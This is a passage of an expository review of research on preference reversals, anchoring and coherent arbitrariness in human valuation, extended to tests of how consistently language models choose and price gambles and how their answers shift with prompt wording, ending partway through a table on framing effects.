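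In a 1990 study, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tried to separate circular preferences from mispricing as causes of preference reversal. They chose a sure amount X in advance and asked people to compare each gamble with X as well as with the other gamble. They then examined the reversals in which X was above the person's price for the P-bet and below her price for the $-bet. Someone who prices the $-bet above X but chooses X over the $-bet has overpriced that gamble, judged by her own choices.

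They ran a similar study with delayed payments, where a larger, later payment replaced the $-bet and a smaller, sooner one replaced the P-bet. Li and Loomes (2022) reproduce the study's data in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*. The table gives the share of the diagnosed reversals that showed each pattern.

| $-bet or X? | P-bet or X? | Diagnosis | Gambles | Delayed payments |
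|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-bet | X | Circular preferences | 10% | 15% |
| X | X | $-bet overpriced | 66% | 55% |
| $-bet | P-bet | P-bet underpriced | 6% | 12% |
| X | P-bet | Both mispriced | 18% | 18% |

By this method, overpricing of the $-bet is the main cause and circular preferences are a minor one. But Li and Loomes point out that the method leaves out every reversal in which X fell outside the two prices, which was just under half of the reversals in the gambling study and almost two thirds in the study of delayed payments. The method also cannot detect overpricing of the P-bet.

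They illustrate the problem with someone whose preferences are circular. Her choices imply that a later payment is worth £925 today and a sooner one £875, but she chooses the sooner one when offered both. Suppose she overstates both values when asked for them directly, giving £1,250 and £1,150. If X is £1,200, she will choose X over either payment, and under the method only the later one will count as overpriced. The method would detect her circular preferences only if X were between £875 and £925.

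A further difficulty is that people's choices vary from one occasion to the next, and random variation can look like circular preferences. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) show this in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* with a hypothetical person who considers a P-bet and a $-bet equally good. Her responses to the $-bet vary more. When a sure amount is somewhat better than either gamble, she still chooses the $-bet over it 27% of the time, but the P-bet only 7% of the time. The chances of the two possible cycles are then:

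- $-bet over money, money over P-bet, P-bet over $-bet: 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5 ≈ 12.6%
- P-bet over money, money over $-bet, $-bet over P-bet: 0.07 × 0.73 × 0.5 ≈ 2.6%

The first cycle, which matches the usual preference reversal, is about five times as common as the second, even though her underlying preferences aren't circular.

To deal with this, Loomes and Pogrebna had people choose between each gamble and a range of sure amounts, repeating each choice four times. From these choices they estimated the amount at which each person would choose the gamble half the time. Participants also chose directly between the two gambles eight times. In the second experiment, 184 people also stated the value of each gamble four times by moving a slider. The slider instructions avoided mentioning buying, selling or prices.

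| Second experiment | P-bet: 80% chance of £12 | $-bet: 25% chance of £50 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | £9.60 | £12.50 |
| Average value inferred from choices | £8.18 | £6.55 |
| Average value stated directly | £8.87 | £18.32 |

When the researchers inferred values from choices, only 13 people showed a reversal, 12 of them in the usual direction. When they used the values people stated directly, 117 people showed the usual reversal and one showed the opposite. Of those 117, 85 chose the P-bet all eight times even though their typical value for the $-bet was above £12, the most the P-bet can pay.

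This is good evidence that, for gambles, reversals come mainly from the difference between choosing and valuing. It comes from only two pairs of gambles, but the first experiment, with a different pair and 101 people, also found few reversals in values inferred from choices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman were therefore right about the $-bet but probably wrong about the P-bet, which people overvalued slightly.

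For delayed payments, by contrast, circular preferences seem to explain many of the reversals. Li and Loomes used the same approach with £1,600 in a year and a half and £2,500 in five years. Using stated values, they found 47 reversals in the usual direction and one in the other among 102 people. Using values inferred from choices, they found 38 and two. The study used only one pair of payments, though, and they were hypothetical.

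Researchers judge a price too high or too low by comparing it with people's choices, but choices are not necessarily more accurate. In Li and Loomes' data, the average values inferred from choices imply that people discount the sooner payment by 49% a year, while the average stated values imply 18%, which is closer to ordinary rates of return. For delayed payments, at least, choices may distort people's preferences more than stated values do.

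### Why the $-bet gets such a high price

Economists initially suspected the mechanism that Grether and Plott used to encourage participants to price gambles honestly. After a participant states a price, the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the participant sells the gamble for the offer. Otherwise she plays the gamble. She could miss a good offer if she asks for more than the gamble is worth to her, or sell for too little if she asks for less, so stating its true value to her seems best.

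The argument depends on expected utility theory. Stating a price creates a new gamble, with some chance of playing the original and some chance of receiving a random sum. Several economists pointed out in the 1980s that someone who doesn't follow expected utility theory may do better by stating a price other than her true one. She could then appear to reverse her preferences even if they are stable.

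Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman avoided this problem by telling participants that they would play either the gamble they had chosen from a pair or the one they had priced higher. Only the order of the prices affected which gamble they played, and the reversals persisted. Loomes and Pogrebna object that this scheme gives people no reason to state accurate amounts, so it is a poor way to measure how much they overprice. But people still have a reason to put the higher price on the gamble they prefer. Reversals also occur with hypothetical payments, where there is no mechanism to misunderstand, so flaws in the mechanism can't be the main cause.

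A more promising explanation is contingent weighting, the idea that the weight people give to each feature of an option depends on the type of answer they have to give. In one version, scale compatibility, a feature gets more weight if it is in the same units as the answer. Prices and payoffs are both in dollars, so people give the payoffs more weight when they price the bets, which favours the $-bet. When they choose between the bets, their answer isn't in dollars, so the probability of winning has more influence, which favours the P-bet.

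Slovic and colleagues tested scale compatibility by replacing the cash prizes with things such as meals and cinema passes, so that payoffs and prices were no longer in the same units. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The drop supports the hypothesis, but the remaining reversals need another explanation.

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people start from the prize and adjust downwards for the chance of not winning it, but don't adjust far enough. This fits Loomes and Pogrebna's data well. The adjustment needed from the $-bet's £50 prize is much larger than from the P-bet's £12 prize, so people should overvalue the $-bet a lot and the P-bet a little. The slider started at zero for both gambles, so anyone who started from the prize did so mentally.

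Loomes and Pogrebna also checked whether people value a gamble by imagining a series of choices between it and sure amounts. If they do, people whose choices imply a high value for the $-bet should also state a high value for it. When participants were ranked by each measure, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.165, where 1 would mean the same order, but the correlation between the stated values of two different $-bets was 0.915. People were consistent within each task, which suggests that they used a regular method for each, but not the same one for both.

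Shubatt and Yang (2024) propose in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* that reversals occur because some gambles are hard to compare with money. Their example is a 19% chance of $23.50 (the $-bet) and a 94% chance of $4.75 (the P-bet), both with an expected value of about $4.47. People can price the P-bet fairly accurately because it is almost the same as receiving $4.75, but the $-bet is harder to price. In Shubatt and Yang's model, someone who is unsure about a price moves towards the middle of the range of plausible answers. The midpoint for the $-bet is $11.75, halfway between $0 and $23.50 and far above its expected value. The midpoint for the P-bet is about $2.38, so its price should, if anything, be slightly too low.

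The model also predicts when reversals should disappear. Suppose people value each gamble by naming the chance of winning $24 that would be just as good. The $-bet is easy to value this way, because it is worth slightly less than a 19% chance of $24. The P-bet is now harder to value. For someone who cares only about expected value, it is worth about a 19% chance, but the plausible range extends from 0% to 94%, so her answer moves up towards 47%. She should then value the P-bet above the $-bet, in line with the usual choice. Shubatt and Yang report that the overall pattern of reversals did disappear when people in their experiments valued gambles this way. They found the same for delayed payments when people named a delay instead of a sum of money.

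Scale compatibility predicts this result too, since giving an answer as a probability should draw attention to probabilities. The P-bet can help distinguish the two theories. In Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment, people's choices implied that the P-bet was worth £8.18, and the midpoint of its range was £6. Shubatt and Yang's model therefore predicts a stated value below £8.18, but the average stated value was £8.87. This is easier to explain if people start from the prize and adjust too little. The test isn't quite fair to the model, which describes how people fill in a list of prices, not how they use a slider. Both processes could also operate at once.

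In Shubatt and Yang's model, people have one stable set of preferences, and reversals occur because those preferences are hard to express in money. Under contingent weighting, people weight a gamble's features differently for each type of question, and there may be no single ranking behind their answers.

### How much of the effect could be noise

In most experiments, people answer each question once, so researchers can't measure how much a person's answers vary. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* by O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) examines what such experiments can establish. These experiments compare the share of people who choose the safer option with the share who value it more highly. Researchers have usually taken a difference between the two shares as evidence against stable preferences.

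That is correct only if choices and valuations are equally noisy. Suppose everyone prefers the P-bet, but their choices reflect this 90% of the time and their prices only 60%. The two shares then differ by 30 points although nobody's preferences have changed. If the noise is as likely to push an answer up as down, each person should favour the same gamble more than half the time in both tasks. With some further assumptions about how preferences vary between people, the group's two shares should also fall on the same side of 50%.

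O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this test to 323 earlier experiments. In 72% of them, more people chose the safer option than valued it more highly, as in the original studies. The two shares were on opposite sides of 50% in only 45% of the experiments, and the difference was statistically reliable in only 20%. When they dropped the assumptions about how preferences vary between people, the share of experiments in which the test produced a rejection fell to 3%.

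Preferences in the other 97% may still have been unstable, because under the weakest assumptions the test can reject stable preferences only if the two shares differ by more than 50 points. In Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment, participants chose the P-bet 80% of the time, but only 25 of the 184 (14%) typically stated a higher value for it. That difference of 66 points exceeds the threshold.

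O'Donoghue and colleagues also analysed more detailed data from 424 experiments in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. They sorted these into 84 groups and assumed that both preferences and noise followed a normal distribution. They rejected the hypothesis of stable average preferences in about 80% of the groups. However, choices were more cautious than valuations in only about half of them. Choices tended to be more cautious when people compared a sure amount with a gamble that had two possible outcomes, while valuations tended to be more cautious when the gamble had three. Neither was consistently more cautious when people compared two gambles with two outcomes each.

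So people do not always look more cautious in their choices than in their valuations. But these experiments mostly asked for the value that would make two options equal, whereas the classic studies asked people to price a P-bet and a $-bet separately in cash. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether the classic reversal has a consistent direction. They do suggest that the method of asking affects answers beyond that reversal. A meta-analysis of 812 estimates of people's attitudes to risk also found systematic violations of procedure invariance (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025).

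### Trading against people who reverse

Preference reversals can cost people money. Suppose someone prices a $-bet at $7 and a P-bet at $4, is willing to buy or sell at those prices, and prefers the P-bet when offered both. A trader can sell her the $-bet for $7, give her the P-bet in exchange for it, and then buy the P-bet back for $4. She has lost $3 and owns neither gamble, so the trader can repeat the cycle, which economists call a money pump.

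Several experimenters have run money pumps on their participants. In 1985, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien found that the money pumps made reversals smaller in dollar terms but not much less frequent. Chu and Chu reported in 1990 that reversals largely disappeared after people had gone through the cycle a few times. In 1996, Cox and Grether reported that when people priced gambles in repeated auctions, the reversals no longer ran mostly in the usual direction by the final rounds.

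Market experience can therefore remove preference reversals, but people seem to need repeated feedback on the same kind of decision. The Las Vegas patrons had plenty of general gambling experience and still reversed. It is also unclear what people learn. They may discover which gamble they preferred all along, or they may learn to keep their prices in line with their choices so that nobody can exploit them. In the second case, they would be constructing a preference, even though their answers end up consistent.

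### Preference reversals in language models

In 2026, a researcher ran a preregistered test of preference reversals on four language models: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The test used 28 pairs of a P-bet and a $-bet, plus eight pairs in which one gamble was clearly better. For each pair, the models answered three questions in separate sessions: which gamble they preferred, and the selling price of each. The researcher asked every question ten times in each of three prompt formats, at each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings, for a total of 25,920 calls.

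Because each answer came from a separate session, the researcher could not count reversals person by person, as in the human studies. Instead, the test measured how often a randomly drawn choice would disagree with a randomly drawn pair of prices. Let p be the share of runs in which the model chooses the P-bet. Let q be the probability that the P-bet gets the higher price, counting a tie as half. Then:

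Inconsistency = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The first term is the chance that the model chooses the P-bet and prices the $-bet higher, which is the usual human reversal. The second is the chance of the opposite reversal. Suppose a model chooses the P-bet in eight runs out of ten, so p = 0.8. Its price for the P-bet is higher than its price for the $-bet in 30% of comparisons, lower in 60% and equal in 10%. Each tie counts as half, so q = 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35. The inconsistency is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59.

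A high inconsistency doesn't necessarily mean that choosing and pricing favour different gambles, because a model that answered every question at random would have p = q = 0.5 and an inconsistency of 50%. The researcher therefore also calculated the minimum disagreement, the difference between p and q. In the example, choices favour the P-bet 80% of the time and prices favour it 35% of the time. They can agree on the P-bet in at most 35% of cases and on the $-bet in at most 20%, so they must disagree in at least 45%.

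The table gives the averages across the four models for the main prompt format, which stated the probabilities as decimals.

| | Lowest reasoning settings | Highest reasoning settings |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chooses P-bet, prices $-bet higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chooses $-bet, prices P-bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Minimum disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

At both settings, most of the inconsistency was in the same direction as in humans. Inconsistency was low for the eight pairs in which one gamble was clearly better, so the models could compare gambles when the chances and the payoffs did not favor different gambles. All four models were more consistent at their highest setting. Claude improved the most and GPT-5.5 the least.

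More reasoning mainly made the answers less random. The inconsistency above the minimum, which depends on random variation in the answers, fell from 14.2 to 3.6 points, while the minimum fell by only about a fifth. At the highest reasoning settings, the models' choices and prices still often favoured different gambles.

One possible reason is that a model with time to reason calculates each gamble's expected value and uses it as the price, but picks the safer gamble when asked to choose. It would then show the usual reversal whenever the $-bet had the higher expected value. Scale compatibility could also apply to models, or they may have learned the pattern from published examples of preference reversals. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

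The objection about unequal noise applies here too, since p and q are the shares that O'Donoghue and colleagues compare. A model with one stable preference could have a p of 0.9 and a q of 0.6 if its prices were noisier than its choices. An average disagreement of 27% could come from many pairs like this, or from fewer pairs in which choices and prices clearly favoured different gambles. Only the second kind of pair would be strong evidence against a stable preference.

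Testing in separate sessions also can't show whether a model would contradict itself within one conversation. Suppose that in 80% of sessions a model answers cautiously and values the P-bet at $8 and the $-bet at $7.50, while in the other 20% it answers boldly and values them at $7 and $12. If it always chooses the gamble it values more, it chooses the P-bet in 80% of sessions (p = 0.8), and no single session contains a reversal. But when the two prices come from different sessions, the P-bet's is higher only if both sessions are cautious, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. The measured inconsistency would then be 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.64 ≈ 42%, and the minimum compatible with those two frequencies would be 0.8 − 0.64 = 16%.

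A mixture of two such ways of answering can't raise the minimum above 25%, which is less than the average at either reasoning setting, but a mixture of more than two could. This problem is smaller in the human studies, because the same person gives the choice and both prices. The closest equivalent for a model would be to ask all three questions in one session and vary their order. However, the model could then adjust its later answers to match its earlier ones, so consistent answers would not show that it had a settled ranking beforehand.

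## Prices that follow an irrelevant number

People also adjust their later answers to match their earlier ones, so they can give consistent prices without starting from a settled value. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), tested this with anchors, which are numbers that people consider just before they give an estimate or a price. They showed 55 MBA students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average shop price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each one. Six randomly drawn students had one of their answers carried out with real money.

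The table gives the average price for four of the products, with students grouped by their two digits.

| Students' digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with the highest digits offered about three times as much as students with the lowest. Yet more than 95% of students priced the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. The ratio between prices was also similar across groups, with the keyboard's average price 1.9 times the trackball's in the lowest-digit group and 2.1 times in the highest. The inconsistency appears only when groups are compared, because students with high digits offered more for the average wine than students with low digits offered for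 the rare one.

Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. The level of people's valuations depends on an irrelevant number, but their order and relative size are sensible.

### Paying people to hear an unpleasant sound

A student who doesn't know what a keyboard costs might take the number as a hint about the shop price. The number would then change her estimate of the price, but perhaps not how much she likes keyboards. Ariely and colleagues therefore used an experience with no shop price, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. People could hear it before deciding how much they would need to be paid to hear it again.

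In one experiment, 132 people at MIT heard the sound for 30 seconds. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, others for 50 cents, and a third group saw no price. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept for sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each. The average was 40 cents after the 10-cent anchor, 60 cents after the 50-cent anchor and 44 cents with no anchor. Every group asked for more money to hear longer sounds, with overall averages of 28, 49 and 66 cents, and the ratios between these prices did not differ reliably between groups.

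Another experiment used sounds ten times as long and took the anchor from the first three digits of each person's social security number, so 678 became $6.78. The 90 participants asked for $5.76 on average if their number was above the median and $3.55 if it was below. Half of them priced the sounds from shortest to longest and half from longest to shortest:

| Order | First price | Second price | Third price |
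|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | 100 seconds: $3.78 | 300 seconds: $5.56 | 600 seconds: $7.15 |
| Longest first | 600 seconds: $5.16 | 300 seconds: $3.65 | 100 seconds: $2.01 |

The first prices are fairly close together, although one sound was six times as long as the other. This makes sense if people had little idea what to charge and stayed near their anchor. They then moved up or down from their own first price. As a result, people who began with the shortest sound wanted $1.91 more for 300 seconds than people who began with the longest.

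If the first answer fixes the later ones, the first anchor should matter more than later ones. Ariely and colleagues tested this with 44 students and three different sounds of similar unpleasantness. Half the students considered 10 cents for the first sound, 50 for the second and 90 for the third, and the other half considered these amounts in reverse. For the third sound, the students who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average and those who had started at 90 asked for 63, so their prices still followed the first anchor. This is hard to explain if people treat each anchor as information about its sound, because the most recent anchor should then have the most influence.

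### How much of the effect survives

Anchoring is one of the most reliable findings in psychology when people estimate facts. People who were first asked whether the Mississippi is longer than 70 miles gave a median estimate of 300 miles, while those first asked about 2,000 miles gave a median of 1,500. The Many Labs project repeated such experiments and found stronger effects than the original study. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten pooled 2,601 effects on judgments of all kinds and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remained large after they corrected for publication bias.

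This success does not automatically carry over to prices. A poor estimate of the Mississippi's length shows only that someone doesn't know it, but a shopper who says how much she would pay for chocolates has no correct answer to match, so an anchored price suggests that her own valuation is unsettled. Schley and Weingarten also found that anchoring tends to weaken or disappear when the anchor is a random number or when people have money at stake, and the experiments on goods combine both conditions.

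Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), repeated the experiment on goods in a laboratory at UCLA, with a computer generating the random number. In the original, the correlation between the anchor and the price ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 across the six products. In the repeat, 78 students stated how much they would pay, and all six correlations were slightly below zero. Two further experiments, on selling prices, produced correlations between −0.11 and 0.21. With samples of this size, each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so a small effect could have gone undetected, but one as large as the original is very unlikely to have been missed for every product.

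Fudenberg and colleagues also had 108 people price simple lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and the highest correlation was 0.08. They suggest that people are familiar enough with risky choices to have stable values for them. That explanation is doubtful because people badly overprice $-bets. A simpler explanation is that a lottery's text gives people other numbers to work from. An even chance of $100, for example, readily suggests a price near $50.

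Maniadis, Tufano and List published a replication of the first experiment with sounds in 2014. People with the high anchor asked for 29% more than people with the low anchor, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the original experiment, they asked for 50% more.

Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, did find the effect. In their first experiment, with 116 students, the average price rose by 19 cents for each extra dollar in the anchor. Their data also reproduce the finding that relative prices stay fairly stable while the anchor shifts absolute prices. The average price of a fancy dinner voucher rose from $28 in the lowest fifth of anchors to $51 in the highest, but in every fifth, students offered between 38% and 51% more for the fancy dinner than for a normal one.

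*On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) reports a larger experiment that found no reliable effect. In Amsterdam, 316 people rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, and then stated the lowest price they would accept. People who rolled a price above the median asked for €6.07 and the rest asked for €5.79, a difference that chance could easily explain.

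Ioannidis and colleagues also collected results from earlier experiments with real payments. The table shows some of them, comparing people with high anchors to people with low ones. Bergman and colleagues repeated the experiment on goods in Sweden.

| Study | What people priced | People | Prices after high anchors | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | Six goods | 55 | 71% higher | 0.84 |
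| Bergman and colleagues, 2010 | Six goods | 116 | 43% higher | 0.79 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Six goods (buying) | 78 | 1% lower | about 0 |
| Maniadis and colleagues, 2014 | Unpleasant sounds | 116 | 29% higher | 0.22 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Goods, in three experiments | 392 | 30% higher | 0.62 |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | Wine | 316 | 5% higher | 0.09 |

An irrelevant number can move prices, but usually by much less than it did in 2003. In the later experiments on goods shown here, the percentage effect ranges from zero to about three fifths of the 2003 figure. Ioannidis and colleagues also list two larger effects on familiar goods, with prices 53% and 400% higher after high anchors. The 400% result comes from only 46 people and an anchor that they class as informative.

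Ioannidis and colleagues think the results differ because some people mistake the anchor for information. In their analysis, anchors had no effect when researchers made it obvious that the number was random, but a sizeable effect when it was informative or might have seemed so. In two experiments by Chapman and Johnson, 34% and 15% of participants thought that even a social security number was informative. In *Not all anchors are created equal* (2013), Sugden, Zheng and Zizzo similarly found anchoring for familiar goods only when the anchor was framed as a plausible price.

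The evidence for this explanation is thin. All the results with obviously random anchors come from two papers, one by Fudenberg and colleagues and one by Ioannidis and colleagues themselves. The classification is also debatable. Yoon and colleagues had some students draw their number from a deck of 100 cards, which seems about as random as pressing a key on a computer. Those students' prices rose by 21 cents per dollar of anchor, compared with 18 cents for students who used their social security numbers. Ioannidis and colleagues still count the cards as possibly informative, because the instructions did not rule out a link between the number and the true price.

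If they are right, anchored prices resemble the framing effects that come from information leakage. A shopper who mistakes the number for a hint about quality or shop price can change her offer even if her tastes are stable. This explanation fits the sounds less well, because people had just heard them and they had no shop price, but those experiments also most need a large replication.

### Whether people build their values or find them

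Coherent arbitrariness fits well with Slovic's view that people construct many preferences while answering. Ariely and colleagues suggest how it might arise. A shopper starts with a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for an average wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one. If her number is 25, it falls within both ranges, so neither settles whether she should buy at that price. If she says yes to the average wine, she has a precedent, and the rare wine must be worth more than $25 to her. Each later answer follows sensibly from the one before, even though she could easily have said no to the first wine.

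Charles Plott, who had tried with Grether to explain away preference reversals, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them, and their early answers contain many mistakes. An anchor would then distort the first few prices people give and lose its influence as they learned.

Both views predict that answers become more consistent with experience, so growing consistency doesn't show which is right. But if people are discovering a value, groups with different anchors should move towards the same price, whereas if they are constructing one, each group can settle at its own.

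Ariely and colleagues ran this comparison in an auction. Fifty-three students, in groups of six to eight, bid for the chance to earn money by listening to the sound. The three lowest bidders heard it and received the amount of the fourth-lowest bid. Some groups had first considered a low anchor of 10 cents and others a high anchor of $1. Over nine rounds, bids converged within seven of the eight groups, but the bids of the low-anchor and high-anchor groups did not move closer to each other. For the 60-second sound, the average bid was 67 cents in the low-anchor groups and $2.11 in the high-anchor groups.

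That result favours the view that people construct their preferences, as does the lack of convergence when individuals priced the sound nine times, but neither is decisive. Both experiments lasted only about 25 minutes. In the individual one, people with the high anchor asked for too much money to hear the sound in most rounds. They heard 2.8 sounds on average, compared with 4.5 for people with the low anchor, so they had less of the experience that is supposed to correct mistakes. The auction also needs repeating, because the effect in the individual experiment shrank so much in replication.

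Ioannidis and colleagues let their participants trade the wine in markets of two or eight people and then asked for their selling prices again. The average distance between a person's price and the group's original average fell from €2.06 to €1.64. But the anchor had not affected the original prices, so they could not test whether trading would bring the prices of differently anchored people closer together. Participants may also have used other traders' bids to estimate what the wine cost in shops, rather than to learn about their own tastes.

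Another way to tell whether an anchor biases only the response or changes the underlying preference is to test whether its effect lasts. In *Procedure Invariance Violations in Consumer Behavior*, Yoon (2018) reasons that a response bias should fade while a changed preference should last, and he reports that the effect on prices does persist. This counts against a temporary distortion, but people who remember their first price and repeat it would produce the same result.

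An anchor seems to leave some attitudes unchanged. After pricing the long sounds, participants ranked 300 seconds of the noise among ten everyday annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or finding that the milk had gone off. The anchor had no detectable effect on the ranking, even though it had changed the price by more than $2. People apparently knew how unpleasant the sound was but not what that was worth in dollars.

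The same difficulty arises when no money is involved. In another experiment, 59 people at Berkeley chose between drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar and listening to the sound. Those who had first considered one minute of sound would listen for up to 82 seconds, on average, to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those who had first considered three minutes. Both groups would put up with more noise to avoid a larger drink. People seem to dislike each thing but construct the rate at which they would trade one for the other.

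Ordinary shopping may give people a stable sense of what the goods they buy often are worth to them, which would help explain the weak results for wine and chocolates. But it may only teach them what those goods cost. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec go further and doubt that people reliably know whether even a familiar activity is pleasant. If people don't know this, a voluntary trade won't necessarily leave both sides better off, contrary to what economists usually assume.

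### Why consistent answers within a session prove little

Suppose an agent has no price in mind for an unpleasant sound, but treats 30 seconds as twice as bad as 10 seconds and 60 seconds as three times as bad. It sets its first price equal to whatever number it has just seen and sets the other prices in proportion.

| Sound | Session that opens with 20¢ | Session that opens with 50¢ |
|---|---|---|
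| 10 seconds | 20¢ | 50¢ |
| 30 seconds | 40¢ | $1.00 |
| 60 seconds | 60¢ | $1.50 |

A researcher who runs only one session will find nothing wrong. The agent always sets a higher price for longer sounds, the ratios are exact, and it will repeat each price if asked again. Its choices will also match its prices. In the first session, for example, it will accept 80 cents for the 60-second sound, but in the second it will refuse the same offer. The order and ratios of its prices stay the same across sessions while the prices themselves change, and more questions in the same session would not reveal this.

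Repeating the session with the same opening number doesn't help either. The researcher has to change the number and compare the price levels. The economist Gary Becker made a related point in 1962, showing that even shoppers who choose at random from what they can afford will, on average, buy less of something when its price rises. Sensible responses to a change are therefore weak evidence that people have a fixed valuation.

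The same problem arises with language models. A model that has just priced an average wine at $25 can use that answer, which is still in its context, to price a rare one at $40. To test for coherent arbitrariness, a researcher could vary an irrelevant number in the prompt and ask for each item's price in a separate session. If the overall level of prices shifted with the number, that would show arbitrariness. If the model still priced the rare wine above the average one, it could not have relied on an earlier answer, so the order would be better evidence of a stable ranking than it is in people, who remember what they said.

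The shop price of a keyboard may appear many times in a model's training data, so a price that stays the same whatever the number could be recall. Items without a market price, such as the unpleasant sound, avoid this problem. The prompt should also make clear that the number is random. Otherwise, a model that moves its price towards the number may be using it as a reasonable hint, the same ambiguity that has made the human results hard to interpret.

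## How much language models' answers depend on wording

An irrelevant number in a prompt shouldn't change a model's answer, and neither should many other details. Researchers have also varied the formatting, the labels and order of the options, the phrasing of the question, and whether the text describes outcomes as gains or losses. Adding a line break is a stronger test than switching between gain and loss wording, which can carry information that a line break normally doesn't.

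It also matters whether the question has a correct answer. A model that solves a sum under one phrasing and gets it wrong under another has made a mistake, and better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a choice between a sure option and a gamble of equal expected value has no correct answer, so a more capable model won't necessarily choose more consistently across wordings.

### Formatting, labels and order

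In 2024, Sclar and colleagues reported that small formatting changes could substantially change a model's performance even when the meaning stayed the same. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, cite this as a reason not to trust a result from a single prompt. That advice still seems sound, but the finding comes from models several generations old and is weak evidence of how sensitive current models are to formatting.

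More recently, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested the effect of order in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* by asking 20 models to choose between pairs of gambles. They presented each pair in both orders and ran each prompt ten times. To score a model, they took the share of runs in which it chose a given gamble under each order and subtracted the difference between the two shares from 1. A model that chose a gamble in 90% of runs when that gamble came first and 30% when it came second would score 0.4.

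The models fell into two groups. The reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made almost the same choices whichever gamble came first. Order strongly influenced the conversational models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. But the first gamble was always called Option A, so the experiment can't distinguish a bias towards the first option from a bias towards the letter A.

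A bias toward one answer label can hide a framing effect. Suppose a model always answers "A", and the researcher labels the sure option "A" in half of the runs with each wording. The model will choose the sure option 50% of the time under both gain and loss wording, so its framing gap will be zero even though it ignored what the options said.

### Easy questions and small variations

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably 18 recent models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 families of four related prompts. The prompts in a family require the same skill but differ in features such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image.

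The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer each of the four prompts in a family correctly four times in a row. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Much of the drop is arithmetic. Each model answered every prompt six times. If it was right c times, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is:

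C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four answers from c. If five of six answers (83%) are correct, the prompt's score is 5/15, or 33%. The family's score is the product of its four prompts' scores. A model that was right 97% of the time on every prompt would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The top models did better because their errors were concentrated in a few prompts.

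Only part of the unreliability comes from differences between prompts. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and the other half from prompts that it got wrong every time. The consistent failures are more relevant here, because a model often failed one prompt every time but solved very similar ones. In one family of prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 errors. This suggests that the variant was harder for models in some way that reviewers hadn't noticed, not that the models were reacting at random to its surface details.

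The test doesn't directly measure description invariance, because the variants can have different correct answers. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. On text-only families, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, so models are probably more reliable on ordinary easy questions than these figures suggest.

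### Choosing between a sure option and a gamble

Researchers first tested how gain-loss wording affects language models by using classic problems from psychology. Binz and Schulz found a framing effect in GPT-3 in 2023. That year, Hagendorff and colleagues found that intuitive mistakes on trick questions became more common as models grew and then mostly disappeared in later chat models. Framing effects have lasted longer, perhaps because framing problems, unlike trick questions, have no correct answer.

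Chandramouli and Gernand tested six models on four scenarios: an outbreak, a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire. In each, 600 people or other units were at risk. The sure option saved a third of them, and the gamble saved all or none. Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version, and each model answered each version 30 times in separate sessions. In some runs, the model could first read up to four of seven information cards on topics such as costs, timing and the worst case.

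| Model | Chose sure option without cards (gain / loss) | Gap without cards (points) | Gap with 2 cards | Gap with 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
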